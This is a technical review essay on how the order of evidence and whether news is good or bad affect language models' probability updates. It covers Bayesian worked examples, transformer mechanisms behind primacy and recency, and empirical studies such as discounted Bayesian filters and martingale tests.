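# Signal order and good-news bias in language models' belief updating

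## Background: updating on several signals, and when order should not matter

Belief updating is the revision of a probability when new evidence comes in. Language models now often do this when they read test results, reviews or forecasts and state how likely an outcome is. Researchers ask whether the size of each revision matches the strength of the evidence, and whether good news moves a model further than equally strong bad news. Economists and psychologists had already studied the same questions in people. In studies of both people and models, the evidence is presented in some order, and the order alone can change the final judgment. An experimenter who overlooks this can mistake a tendency to overweight early or late evidence for a good-news bias.

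### A proposal and four reports

Suppose a model has to estimate the chance that a proposal succeeds. Before any evidence, the chance is 50%. The model then reads four reports by four people who worked separately. Each report predicts success or failure, and each is correct two times in three, whether the proposal will succeed or fail. Each report is a *signal*, a piece of evidence that bears on the question. Experiments on people have used similar set-ups. *Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) used signals that were true with probability two-thirds, and *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) showed participants four signals one after another.

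Bayes' rule gives the correct response to each report. It is simplest in odds, where a probability p has odds p/(1−p):

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid r)}{P(\text{failure}\mid r)}=\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})}\times\frac{P(r\mid \text{success})}{P(r\mid \text{failure})}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of the report r. A report that predicts success is twice as probable if the proposal is going to succeed (2/3) as if it is going to fail (1/3), so it doubles the odds. A report that predicts failure halves them. Taking logarithms turns the doubling and halving into adding and subtracting log 2 = 0.693. If the model has read n₊ reports for success and n₋ for failure, starting from a probability p₀, then

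$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+0.693\,(n_+-n_-)$$

Only the counts appear on the right. Sarnoff works with the same formula for coloured cards drawn from one of two decks, and points out that two cards of one colour and one of the other are worth exactly as much as a single card. With two reports on each side everything cancels, and a 50% prior returns to 50%. Six orders are possible, and here are four of them:

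| Order of reports | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + − − | 50% | 66.7% | 80% | 66.7% | 50% |
| + − + − | 50% | 66.7% | 50% | 66.7% | 50% |
| − + + − | 50% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 50% |
| − − + + | 50% | 33.3% | 20% | 33.3% | 50% |

The middle columns differ because the model has read different reports by then, so it can reasonably give 80% in one row and 20% in another after two reports. Only the last column compares judgments based on the same evidence.

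Percentage points can be misleading when comparing responses to good and bad news. From 80%, one more report for success should raise the estimate by 8.9 points, while one for failure should lower it by 13.3, so a perfect Bayesian would seem to give more weight to bad news. In log odds, both changes have the same size, 0.693. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measures the weight of a piece of evidence as the change in log odds it produces, expressed in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm). On this scale, each report about the proposal has a weight of 3.01 decibans.

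The sum holds only if the four people worked separately. If the second report just rewords the first, it should add nothing. Models do not reliably discount such repetition. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrased repetitions of one document often matched or approached the persuasive power of distinct documents. An experimenter who wants independent signals therefore has to make it clear that they are independent.

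### When the order is irrelevant

Order does not matter when a sequence of observations is *exchangeable*, meaning that every rearrangement of it has the same probability. The four reports are exchangeable. Any particular order of two successes and two failures has probability (2/3)²(1/3)² = 4/81, whether the proposal is going to succeed or fail. Exchangeable observations can still be related. Here, one report for success raises the chance that the next one also predicts success from 1/2 to 5/9, because it makes success itself more likely. The reports are independent only given the outcome.

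A strict reading of the definition is narrower than necessary here. Suppose one of the four authors is right nine times in ten. That author's report has a weight of log 9 = 2.197 wherever it appears, so the total is still the same in every order, provided the report stays matched with its author's track record.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a company that compares a new headache drug with ibuprofen in 100 patients and records who is free of symptoms after four hours. The trial is designed so that the order of the patients doesn't matter, which makes a prediction incoherent if it changes when the patients are shuffled. The paper also explains a result that goes back to Bruno de Finetti. Under mild conditions, a system that treats a sequence as exchangeable, meaning equally probable in any order, predicts as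 though it were using Bayes' rule to infer some fixed hidden quantity, and the converse also holds.

### When the order carries information

All of this assumes that the thing being estimated does not change. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, studied a case where it can. They had models read successive snapshots of intensive-care patients and estimate the risk that each patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours. This morning's oxygen reading should count for more than yesterday's, because the patient's condition may have changed in between.

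Suppose the proposal's prospects reverse with probability 10% between one report and the next, and each report describes the prospects on its own date. The correct estimate is then about 38% after two reports for success followed by two for failure, and about 62% after the opposite order. The order of the same four reports now justifies a 24-point difference, because the prospects may have changed since the older ones. Finding that a model gives more weight to the later of several dated reports therefore does not show an error.

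Order also matters when one document corrects another. If the fourth document withdraws the first because its author used the wrong figures, the right response is to undo whatever update the first one caused. The withdrawal is not an independent opinion about the proposal, and it makes sense only in relation to an earlier document. If it came first, a reader could reasonably assume that the report after it was the corrected version.

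So a test for order effects needs a fixed outcome and separate reports, and the prompt has to make both clear. Otherwise there is no correct answer to compare with the model's.

### What the model does with a sequence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The *context window* is the stretch of tokens the model can draw on at once; here it holds the instructions, the four reports and the question. For each token, an operation called *attention* computes a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. In most chat models, it uses only earlier tokens. The weights can depend on a token's position as well as its content.

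Nothing in this design forces the model to give the same answer for all six orders of the reports. Falck and colleagues note that this invariance is not hard-coded into transformers, so a model can at best approximate it. In their tests, several models, up to GPT-4, departed from a necessary condition for exchangeability, especially when they had to generate long runs of further data. Those models are old, and generating data is a different task from judging a proposal, so the architectural point is more relevant here than the test results. Why some positions get more weight is a separate question. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), for example, links better recall of early items partly to the left-to-right design.

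### Order effects

An *order effect* is a change in judgment when the same signals appear in a different order. It depends on the *position weight*, which is how far a signal at a given position moves the judgment relative to the signal's evidential strength. A Bayesian reading the four reports gives every position a weight of 1. *Primacy* is extra weight on early signals, and *recency* is extra weight on late ones. If a reader counted the last report double and the others correctly, their judgment would end at 33% after + + − − and at 67% after − − + +.

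People show such effects, though unevenly. In Sarnoff's experiment with cards that pointed to the right deck 60% of the time, participants who saw one card for each side gave final estimates that averaged 8.2 percentage points higher when the card in favour came last. With longer sequences, most participants gave much the same answer in every order, but between a quarter and a third overreacted whenever the latest card contradicted the earlier ones. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) had already reported recency effects in people given conflicting evidence, even after training in the task.

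In language models, the direction of the order effect varies. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found a recency effect: models relied more on whichever of two assertions came immediately before the question. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* reports something closer to primacy. Given the same balanced evidence, models tended to stay nearer their prior belief when the supportive half came first. Igoe and colleagues moved a single supporting result among four places in a list of otherwise neutral results. In a classifier they trained for the task, the result raised the log odds by 1.01 decibans more in first place than in later ones, about a third of the evidential weight of one report on the proposal. Claude Opus 5 showed a slight opposite effect of 0.27 decibans.

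*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting unknown functions. Given a fixed set of observations, the Gaussian process reached the same final state regardless of their order, but the language model's final state depended on the order. This shows that order effects need not come from the evidence itself.

### Good news, bad news and answer options

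News is good or bad only if someone prefers one outcome. Coutts created that preference by attaching an $80 prize to an event. With a language model, the experimenter has to assume a preference, for example because the prompt casts the model as the proposal's author. Under that assumption, a report that predicts success is a *favourable* signal and one that predicts failure is an *unfavourable* signal. A *valence effect* is a difference in the weight given to equally strong signals because some are favourable and others unfavourable.

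*Belief Bias Identification* (2024) describes this with two numbers, α for responsiveness to successes and β for responsiveness to failures, and speaks of a good-news effect when α is larger than β. Carried over to the log odds of the proposal, the idea is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+0.693\,(\alpha n_+-\beta n_-)$$

With α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, two reports on each side take the model from 50% to about 64% in all six orders. A model that gives more weight to recent reports but treats both sides equally ends above or below 50%, depending on which reports came last. The two patterns are easy to tell apart, but only if the experimenter tries several orders.

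The *asymmetry estimate* is the measured difference between responses to favourable and unfavourable signals, whatever its cause. In Coutts's study, participants gave negative signals more weight than affirmative ones, even for events in which they had no stake, so that no news was good or bad. The asymmetry was stronger after sequences with more negative signals. Coutts concluded that asymmetric updating is not good evidence of a motivated bias.

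A model can also combine evidence consistently and still have a valence effect. Igoe and colleagues gave models a supporting result, a constructed mirror image that refuted the hypothesis, and then both together, and checked whether the joint weight equalled the sum of the single ones. They averaged over the two orders of the pair so that order effects would cancel. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was off by only 0.26 decibans, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, was off by 7.54 when it answered without reasoning first, which is about the weight of two and a half reports. But the test compares each model with its own responses to the single results, so a model that gave good news twice the weight of bad could still pass by adding those weights correctly.

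The order of the answer options can also bias a model, separately from the order of the reports. If the prompt ends with a choice between "A: succeeds" and "B: fails", a model may lean toward A because A comes first, without giving any report more or less weight. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) studied such biases in choices between résumés and between paint colours, and explicitly distinguished them from a bias toward certain places in the input regardless of content. The three models they tested tended to pick the first option when all the options were good and a later one when they were poor. Shuffling the reports does not balance the order of the answers, or vice versa.

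### What has to be excluded

Published results differ on whether language models update more on good news or bad news. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, chose between slot machines. The fitted learning rate was 0.87 for outcomes that were better than expected and 0.10 for outcomes that were worse, and the asymmetry vanished when the prompt described someone else making the choices. Zeng and Zhang found the reverse tendency. Strong evidence that a patient was getting worse raised the estimated risk by 45 points on average, while matched evidence of improvement lowered it by 26. They found that unequal room for the estimate to rise or fall did not explain the gap for moderate and strong evidence.

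Suppose a model reads two favourable and two unfavourable reports on the proposal and answers 60%. It may have started at 60% and weighed every report correctly, which is plausible because *OptimismBench* (2026) found an optimistic lean in the forecasts of 14 out of 16 models. The favourable reports may have been more convincingly written, or "succeeds" may have come first among the answers. The model may have treated the reports as news about a changing situation, in which case the later ones deserved more weight. If none of this applies, we still need to check where the favourable reports appeared in the sequence, and whether the model would have given any report in those positions the same extra weight.

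## Why position changes a signal's weight in a transformer

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In each of its layers, often several dozen, attention mixes other tokens' vectors into that vector. The answer comes from the vector at the last token of the prompt, so a report on the proposal can change the answer only if some of its content gets there. How much gets there depends on where the report appears in the prompt. The causal mask, residual connections, position encodings and training all contribute to this.

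### The causal mask

A *causal mask* prevents each token from attending to later tokens. The first token can therefore affect the vector of every later token, while the last token affects only its own.

Take a prompt of three tokens, and suppose that each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and whatever comes before it. Row i of this matrix gives the mixture at token i:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}$$

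After one layer, the last token holds a third of each input, so no position has an advantage. The second layer mixes vectors that are already mixtures, which means multiplying the matrix by itself:

$$M^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac34&\tfrac14&0\\ \tfrac{11}{18}&\tfrac{5}{18}&\tfrac{2}{18}\end{pmatrix}$$

A second layer raises the first token's share at the last position from 33% to 61%, and a third raises it to 79%. The share grows because the first token's content has more routes to the last position than the other tokens' content. In two layers, it can stay at the first position and then move to the last, pass through the second position, or move to the last position in the first layer and stay there. The second token's content has two routes, and the third's has one.

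Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses this matrix as a model of an untrained transformer, whose random weights make attention nearly uniform. For a long prompt, with x running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the influence of position x after H layers is

$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}$$

Influence here means how much a small change to the input at position x would change the vector at the last token. If four equally long reports filled the prompt, each would have a quarter of the influence after one layer. After two layers, the shares would be about 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, from first to last.

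Attention in a trained model is far from uniform, but the drift towards the start doesn't depend on uniformity. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, treat the tokens as points in a graph, with an arrow from each token to every token that can attend to it. Content moves along one arrow per layer. Only the first token has arrows leading, directly or through others, to all the rest. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, never outputs exactly zero, so no arrow ever closes. If the model's weight matrices also stay within bounds, there is some minimum weight ε on every arrow. Each layer then shifts at least that fraction of the later tokens' share to the first token, and the first token never gives any back, because it can attend only to itself. For token j at depth t, the theorem bounds the share by

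$$C\,(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon)^t$$

This goes to zero for every token except the first. Limiting attention to a sliding window of recent tokens slows this decline but doesn't stop it.

The first token of a real prompt is usually a start marker or the first word of the instructions. A complete collapse onto that token would remove the influence of all four reports, so the theorem doesn't predict an advantage for the first one. Deep models in use don't collapse like this. Wu and colleagues, whose theorem leaves out the residual connections, describe the mismatch as an open problem.

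### Residual connections against depth

A *residual connection* adds a layer's input to its output, so every token keeps a copy of what it already held. If the copy and the attention each get half the weight, the example's matrix becomes ½I + ½M, where I is the identity matrix. After two layers, the three tokens have 32%, 24% and 44% of the last position, a small U-shape with the middle token lowest. Residual connections help keep content at its own position, but additional layers shift weight towards the first token. After four layers, the shares are 56%, 24% and 20%, so the last token no longer has the largest share.

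Chowdhury argues that this produces the U-shape, and found it in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random, untrained weights. The right-hand arm of the U is less useful for our purposes than it looks, because in the formula it covers only the last token, which is part of the question when a prompt ends with one. In the trained version of the same model, the raised influence spread over the last 10 to 15% of the tokens. If a prompt has four reports of 100 tokens each followed by a 100-token question, that whole stretch is still inside the question.

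Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, let the balance differ from layer to layer. Layer t has the matrix

$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

where A is the attention matrix and λ the weight of attention against the copy. Multiplying these matrices gives each token's share at the end. Their main assumption is that later tokens attend, on the whole, to later positions than earlier tokens do. Under it they prove that another layer never lowers the combined share of the first k tokens, while a smaller λ, or a position encoding that favours recent tokens, never raises it. Collapse then depends on the sum of the λs and not on depth alone. If the sum stays finite as layers are added, later tokens keep some share; if it grows without limit, the first token takes everything. A fixed λ of one half, as in the example, only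 delays the collapse.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured λ in each layer, predicted the influence of every position in texts of 256 tokens, and compared this with the influence they observed. Turning the predicted profile into the observed one meant moving influence by an average of 9% of the text's length, or about 23 tokens. Without residual connections, the figure was 62%. In six of the models, they then made the attention output 20% weaker or stronger. The theory correctly predicted the direction of all 24 changes in early and late influence, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. These results are good evidence about how information flows, but they don't guarantee a U-shape. The researchers give a counterexample, a three-token attention matrix that meets their assumptions but leaves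 the middle token with 84% of the influence.

An early report can matter a great deal even when a model's upper layers draw almost nothing from its position, because later positions can carry its information. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, moved ten-word windows across texts so that each word took every position in turn, and estimated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction at every layer. In all four of their models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, recent positions gained importance from layer to layer and early ones lost it. This seems to contradict the claim that depth favours the start, but they measured the vector at each position as it stood in that layer, and by the upper layers the vector at a late position already contains information from earlier tokens. In the final layer, the last position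 has to carry nearly everything because the prediction comes from there.

### Position encodings

Attention scores compare the content of two tokens but don't by themselves account for the distance between them. *Position encodings* add that information. The simplest is a decay mask, which subtracts m(i − j) from the score when token i attends to token j. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each additional token of distance multiplies the unnormalized weight by e^(−m). With m = 0.1, a token ten places back has 37% of the unnormalized weight it would have without the mask.

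Many current models use *rotary position encoding*, or RoPE. The attention score depends on how well two vectors match, a query from the attending token and a key from the other one. RoPE rotates both by an angle proportional to their position, so that the match varies with the distance between the tokens. Wu and colleagues analyse the case in which the model mainly uses the slowest rotation and the unrotated vectors point in nearly the same direction. The weight then falls roughly as

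$$e^{-c\,(i-j)^2\theta^2}$$

where θ is typically about 1/10,000 per token. With c = 1, a token 1,000 places back keeps 99% of its weight, so the preference for nearby tokens is slight.

The rotation also doesn't create a preference by itself. Chowdhury shows that rotating random queries and keys leaves the distribution of their scores unchanged, and the untrained Qwen2 model had almost the same influence profile with and without RoPE. Distance affects the scores only after training has aligned the queries and keys. According to *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), most encodings of relative distance work by favouring recent tokens, but a causal mask can also produce a recency preference without any encoding, as earlier work had demonstrated on sequences of about 30 tokens.

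Direct measurements give limited evidence about how position affects the weight of whole reports. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that attention in Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of Llama-3-8B was clearly highest at the current token and its near neighbours. The comparison covered only 16 tokens, fewer than most reports contain, so it doesn't show that the last report gets more attention than the first. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) gives more relevant evidence. It weakened the position term in selected attention heads of two older models, Llama and GPT-J, and found that accuracy on classification tasks then varied less between different orders of the examples in all ten comparisons. The largest drop in the standard deviation was from 0.30 to 0.18 and the smallest from 0.41 to 0.40, so most of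 the sensitivity to order usually remained.

Wu and colleagues also work out what the causal mask and a decay mask do together. Up to constant factors, the share of a token x places back at depth t is

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes and grows with distance, while the exponential shrinks. Their product peaks at x = t/(eᵐ − 1). With m = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back at depth 10 and 285 tokens back at depth 30. In a 200-token prompt, a peak 285 tokens back would fall before the beginning, so the earliest tokens get the most weight, which is primacy. In a 2,000-token prompt, the same network gives the most weight to a region fairly near the end. A strong decay, such as m = 3, puts the peak at or next to the last token, which is recency. The formula has only one peak, so it can't produce a U-shape without something more, such as residual connections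 or a suitable kind of training.

### What training adds

Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the label of a matching item among eight. When the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured the first position, and deeper networks favoured it more. A decay mask or RoPE reduced this bias. They then changed the training data so that the matching item was always first or last. Two-layer networks with position encodings did well at both ends and worse in the middle. Those with a causal mask and no position encoding learned only the preference for the first position. None of the other training distributions they tried produced this U-shaped pattern.

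This doesn't necessarily contradict Chowdhury, who found the U-shape before training. Chowdhury measured influence, and states that it isn't a direct measure of retrieval accuracy, which is what Wu and colleagues tested.

*Lost in the Middle* traces the U-shape to what a model has to retrieve during training. Two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters were trained from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, so every item mattered equally. All the models became almost perfect at this and tended to begin with the start of the list. Another task was to recall only the last one to seven items, and it produced a recency effect. Training on both tasks together gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but now began from either end of the list.

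Recency is unsurprising in a task about recent items, but primacy is more surprising because the whole-list task didn't favour early items. The study tested whether left-to-right processing was responsible by giving the same task to two other designs. A recurrent network, which reads items one after another and updates an internal state, also showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to every other, recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start recall at any position. This supports the left-to-right explanation, although T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its mask. The recurrent network's result also shows that primacy doesn't require causal attention layers.

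The study then disrupted the layers with a strong *attention sink*, where the first token receives a very large share of the attention regardless of its content. The primacy effect disappeared and the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape, but recall of the last few items did not change significantly. The advantages of early and late items therefore seem to rest on partly separate mechanisms, so a model could have either or both.

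Tests on trained models fit this. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) repeated one token several times among random ones and ended the prompt with it. They then measured the probability the model gave to each token that had followed it earlier, averaging over thousands of random prompts to remove any effect of the particular tokens and their order. Mistral-7B favoured tokens that followed late occurrences. Gemma-2-9B favoured those in the middle when there were few repetitions and those at the end when there were many. Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, favoured early ones. No pattern separated the four transformers from the three other models, so architecture alone isn't enough to predict which positions a model will favour.

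### When the input fills the context window

The effect of position also depends on how much of the context window the text fills. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) placed a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. They tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, varying the total length from 6% to 100% of the window. Up to about half the window, accuracy was lowest for passages in the middle. Beyond that, the end kept its advantage, but the advantage of the beginning shrank, and in some cases models did worse with passages at the beginning than in the middle. At full length, accuracy improved as the passage moved closer to the end.

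Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may have seen mostly short texts in training, or that attending to both ends helps more often in short texts, but they didn't test either idea. The result explains some earlier disagreements, since studies with inputs of up to 6,000 tokens had found the dip in the middle and a study with about 100,000 tokens had not.

Four reports of 150 tokens each take up 0.5% of a 128,000-token window, far less than the shortest input in the study. The shift towards recency matters when the signals are long documents, or when an experimenter asks for a judgment after every signal and keeps the whole conversation in the context.

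### From information flow to belief

The work above covers how much a token influences the answer, or whether a model can find a fact, but it doesn't measure how much a report's position changes the weight the model gives it.

Herasimchyk and colleagues measured a token's influence by the size of a gradient and, as a check, by the absolute change in the model's output when they blanked out the token. Neither measure gives the direction of the effect, so a report with a lot of influence might raise the estimate, lower it, or only change how the model phrases its answer.

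Shares of influence also add up to 100%, while evidential weights don't have to add up to any fixed total, so the shares alone don't determine the model's answer. Suppose a model receives three favourable reports and one unfavourable one, each report has a quarter of the influence, and the right answer is 80%. The model will output 67% if it gives every report half the weight it should, and 94% if it gives every report twice the weight it should.

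Recall bears more directly on belief, because a report that the model can't retrieve presumably gets no weight. If the model receives two favourable reports and then two unfavourable ones (+ + − −) but loses the second, one favourable report remains against two unfavourable ones, and the estimate ends at 33%. A model that recalls all four reports but counts the last one double also ends at 33%. Asking the model to repeat the reports would reveal the lost report but not the double counting. The order + − + − would also distinguish the two faults, because losing the second report gives 67%, while doubling the last still gives 33%.

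Veseli and colleagues provide some evidence on how much recall matters by pairing each reasoning question with a question about a fact that the reasoning required. When the models got the fact right, they answered 72 to 82% of the reasoning questions correctly, compared with 35 to 52% when they got it wrong. Their accuracy also depended much less on position when they got the fact right, which suggests that position mattered mainly by making the fact harder to find. The models still made some reasoning errors in these cases, but some of those may also be retrieval failures, since the questions had only two possible answers and a model could get the fact right by guessing.

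These were deductions, in which a model that has the premises only needs to draw the conclusion. Weighing evidence also requires deciding how much each item counts. Failed recall probably doesn't explain the recency effect in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, where models had only two assertions to track. Position can apparently change a signal's weight even when the model finds the signal easily.

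### Predictions for updating tasks

We should expect some order effect by default, and a model that gives the four reports equal weight has learned to compensate. The theories don't predict whether a particular model will show primacy, recency or both, because that depends on its training, its depth, the strength of its residual connections and the length of the prompt.

The structural theories imply that good and bad news have symmetrical effects, because the mask, the residual connections and the position encodings work the same way whether a report is favourable or unfavourable. If position alone makes a model end below 50% after + + − −, it should end equally far above 50% after − − + +. A clear departure from this symmetry needs another explanation. The model may prefer one outcome, but attention also depends on content, and a word like "collapse" may attract more of it than "success"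 does. The structural theories mostly average out such differences.

The text around the reports should matter too. Long instructions move the first report away from the start of the prompt, and a long question moves the last report away from the end, so lengthening the question could change the order effect even if the reports stay the same. Layout within a report may have a similar effect. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, influence in the trained model jumped at the boundaries, with a smaller U-shape inside each excerpt. If favourable reports state their verdict at the start and unfavourable ones state it in the middle, the two kinds may differ in weight even at the same position in the sequence.

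The theories describe how a model computes a single next token, so they are harder to apply when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The model's notes then come directly before its answer, and the original reports are further back. Notes that give all four reports equal emphasis could remove most of an order effect, while notes that emphasize the last report could preserve or increase it.

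The size of the effect doesn't follow from any of these theories. A 61% share for the first token can't be converted into a number of log odds, so the position weights have to be estimated from the model's judgments. If the weights are U-shaped, a single discount factor γ can't describe them. A γ of 0.8 gives four reports the weights 0.51, 0.64, 0.8 and 1, and any γ below 1 also produces weights that rise steadily. Weights such as 1.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.2 would need a separate number for each position.

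## How strongly models weight early and late signals

How a signal's position affects its weight is easiest to study with evidence that is neither good nor bad news. A model that predicts die rolls has no obvious reason to prefer one result, so if its answer changes with the order of the rolls, good or bad news can't be the cause. Researchers have run many such tests since 2024, but few measure how much weight a model gives a single signal at a given position. Most measure how quickly old evidence loses influence, how coherent the predictions are or how often the final answer changes.

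### A discount on old evidence

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, describe recency with one number. A Bayesian filter keeps a probability for every possible value of an unknown quantity θ and updates all of them after each observation. The discounted version first weakens what it already has. It raises each old probability to the power γ, a number between 0 and 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

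$$p'_{t-1}(\theta)\propto\left[p_{t-1}(\theta)\right]^{\gamma}$$

It then multiplies by the likelihood of the new observation. This is Bayes' rule when γ = 1, but when γ is close to 0, the result depends almost entirely on the latest observation.

For the proposal, which either succeeds or fails, the power becomes a multiplication in log odds. If L is the log odds of success and s is +0.693 or −0.693 depending on the report, then

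$$L_t=\gamma L_{t-1}+s_t$$

A report followed by k others keeps a weight of γᵏ. With γ = 0.8, the model ends at 39% after + + − −, 44% after + − + − and 61% after − − + +. The prior is part of L, so it fades too. After four reports, a prior of 80% has only as much influence as a prior of 64% would have without discounting. The weights of an endless series of reports add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 5 here, so no number of favourable reports can take the model above 97%.

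Zhang and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. In one task the models saw rolls of a die that favoured one face, and in the other they saw numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each sequence had 100 observations. Before each one, the researchers recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the possible next outcomes. They then ran the discounted filter on the same data and looked for the γ that brought its predictions closest to the model's:

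$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_{\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{100}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{model},t}\,\|\,p_{\gamma,t}\right)$$

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The best γ was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and it was lower for the instruction-tuned versions. The remaining distance between a model and its own best filter was typically less than 13% of the total error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are competent discounted updaters.

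But the quantity that the models had to estimate changed halfway through. At observation 51, the die began to favour a different face, and the mean of the bell curve jumped from 2 to −2. Discounting older data helps after such a jump. By the end, a filter with γ = 1 has averaged 50 numbers centred on 2 and 50 centred on −2, so its estimate of the mean is near 0. A filter with γ = 0.9 gives about −1.98, close to the true value. A fitted γ below 1 is therefore partly the correct response to this task, and it doesn't show that the models would discount evidence about something fixed. It doesn't show steady forgetting either, because γ is a single number fitted to all 100 steps. A model that weighted everything equally until the jump became apparent, and then dropped the older data, would also get a γ below 1. In a cleaner test, the sequence would have no jump and the model would be told so in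 advance.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a coin with a fixed bias, one at a time, and asked for a prediction after each. With a uniform prior, the correct probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (1+h)/(2+t). The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Forgetting could explain only the smaller models' error. A model that forgets old flips is in effect working from a smaller sample, which keeps its estimate nearer 50%. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 gives an average estimate of about 71%. The larger models' overshooting must have another cause, which a discount factor wouldn't capture.

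### Does order sensitivity refute Bayesian updating?

There is a dispute about how much order sensitivity matters. Falck and colleagues asked whether in-context learning, which is learning from data in the prompt without any change to the model's weights, is Bayesian. They tested the *martingale property*. Given the data so far, the probability of a result should be the same for the next observation as for any later one:

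$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

Suppose a model has read the results of 50 patients and gives the next one a 70% chance of recovery. If it then generates results for 20 more patients itself, its average prediction should still be 70%, because it has received no new information.

Falck and colleagues gave models 50 binary outcomes and had them generate either 25 or 100 more. The shorter continuations mostly matched a Bayesian reference, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but the longer ones failed to match it more often. With bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the reference. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from it when the data were short texts about symptoms and disease. The researchers took this to refute the idea that in-context learning is Bayesian.

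The argument is sound when a model fails the test, but a model can pass and still have a recency bias. For example, a predictor might move its probability of heads a fifth of the way towards each new result. From 70% it goes to 76% after heads and to 56% after tails, and 0.7 × 76 + 0.3 × 56 = 70, so the martingale property holds exactly. Yet starting from 50%, the same predictor ends at 48% after heads and then tails, and at 52% after tails and then heads. The test can therefore miss the order effects that matter when favourable and unfavourable signals come at different positions.

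Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models aren't exactly Bayesian, but argue that the useful question is how much this costs. They measure the cost in log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The expected extra loss compared with a Bayesian predictor b is the KL divergence from b to the model's prediction. Write q^g for the prediction when the data come in order g, and q̄ for the average prediction over all the orders that leave the task unchanged. Then

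$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q^g)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0$$

J is the *order-averaging gain*, the part of the loss that would disappear if the model's predictions were an average over orders.

If a model counts the last of the four reports double, three of the six orders end at 33% and three at 67%, where the correct answer is 50%. Order alone moves the answer by 33 points, yet each answer loses only 0.085 bits. The average over the six orders is 50%, so the first term is zero and the whole 0.085 bits is J.

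Chlon and colleagues measured even smaller losses. After 256 binary observations, Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor, and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.011 bits worse. When the researchers averaged over orders, Qwen2.5-7B's divergence was only 0.0022 bits. This suggests that most of its loss came from order. However, the two figures measure the divergence in opposite directions, so their difference is only a rough estimate of J.

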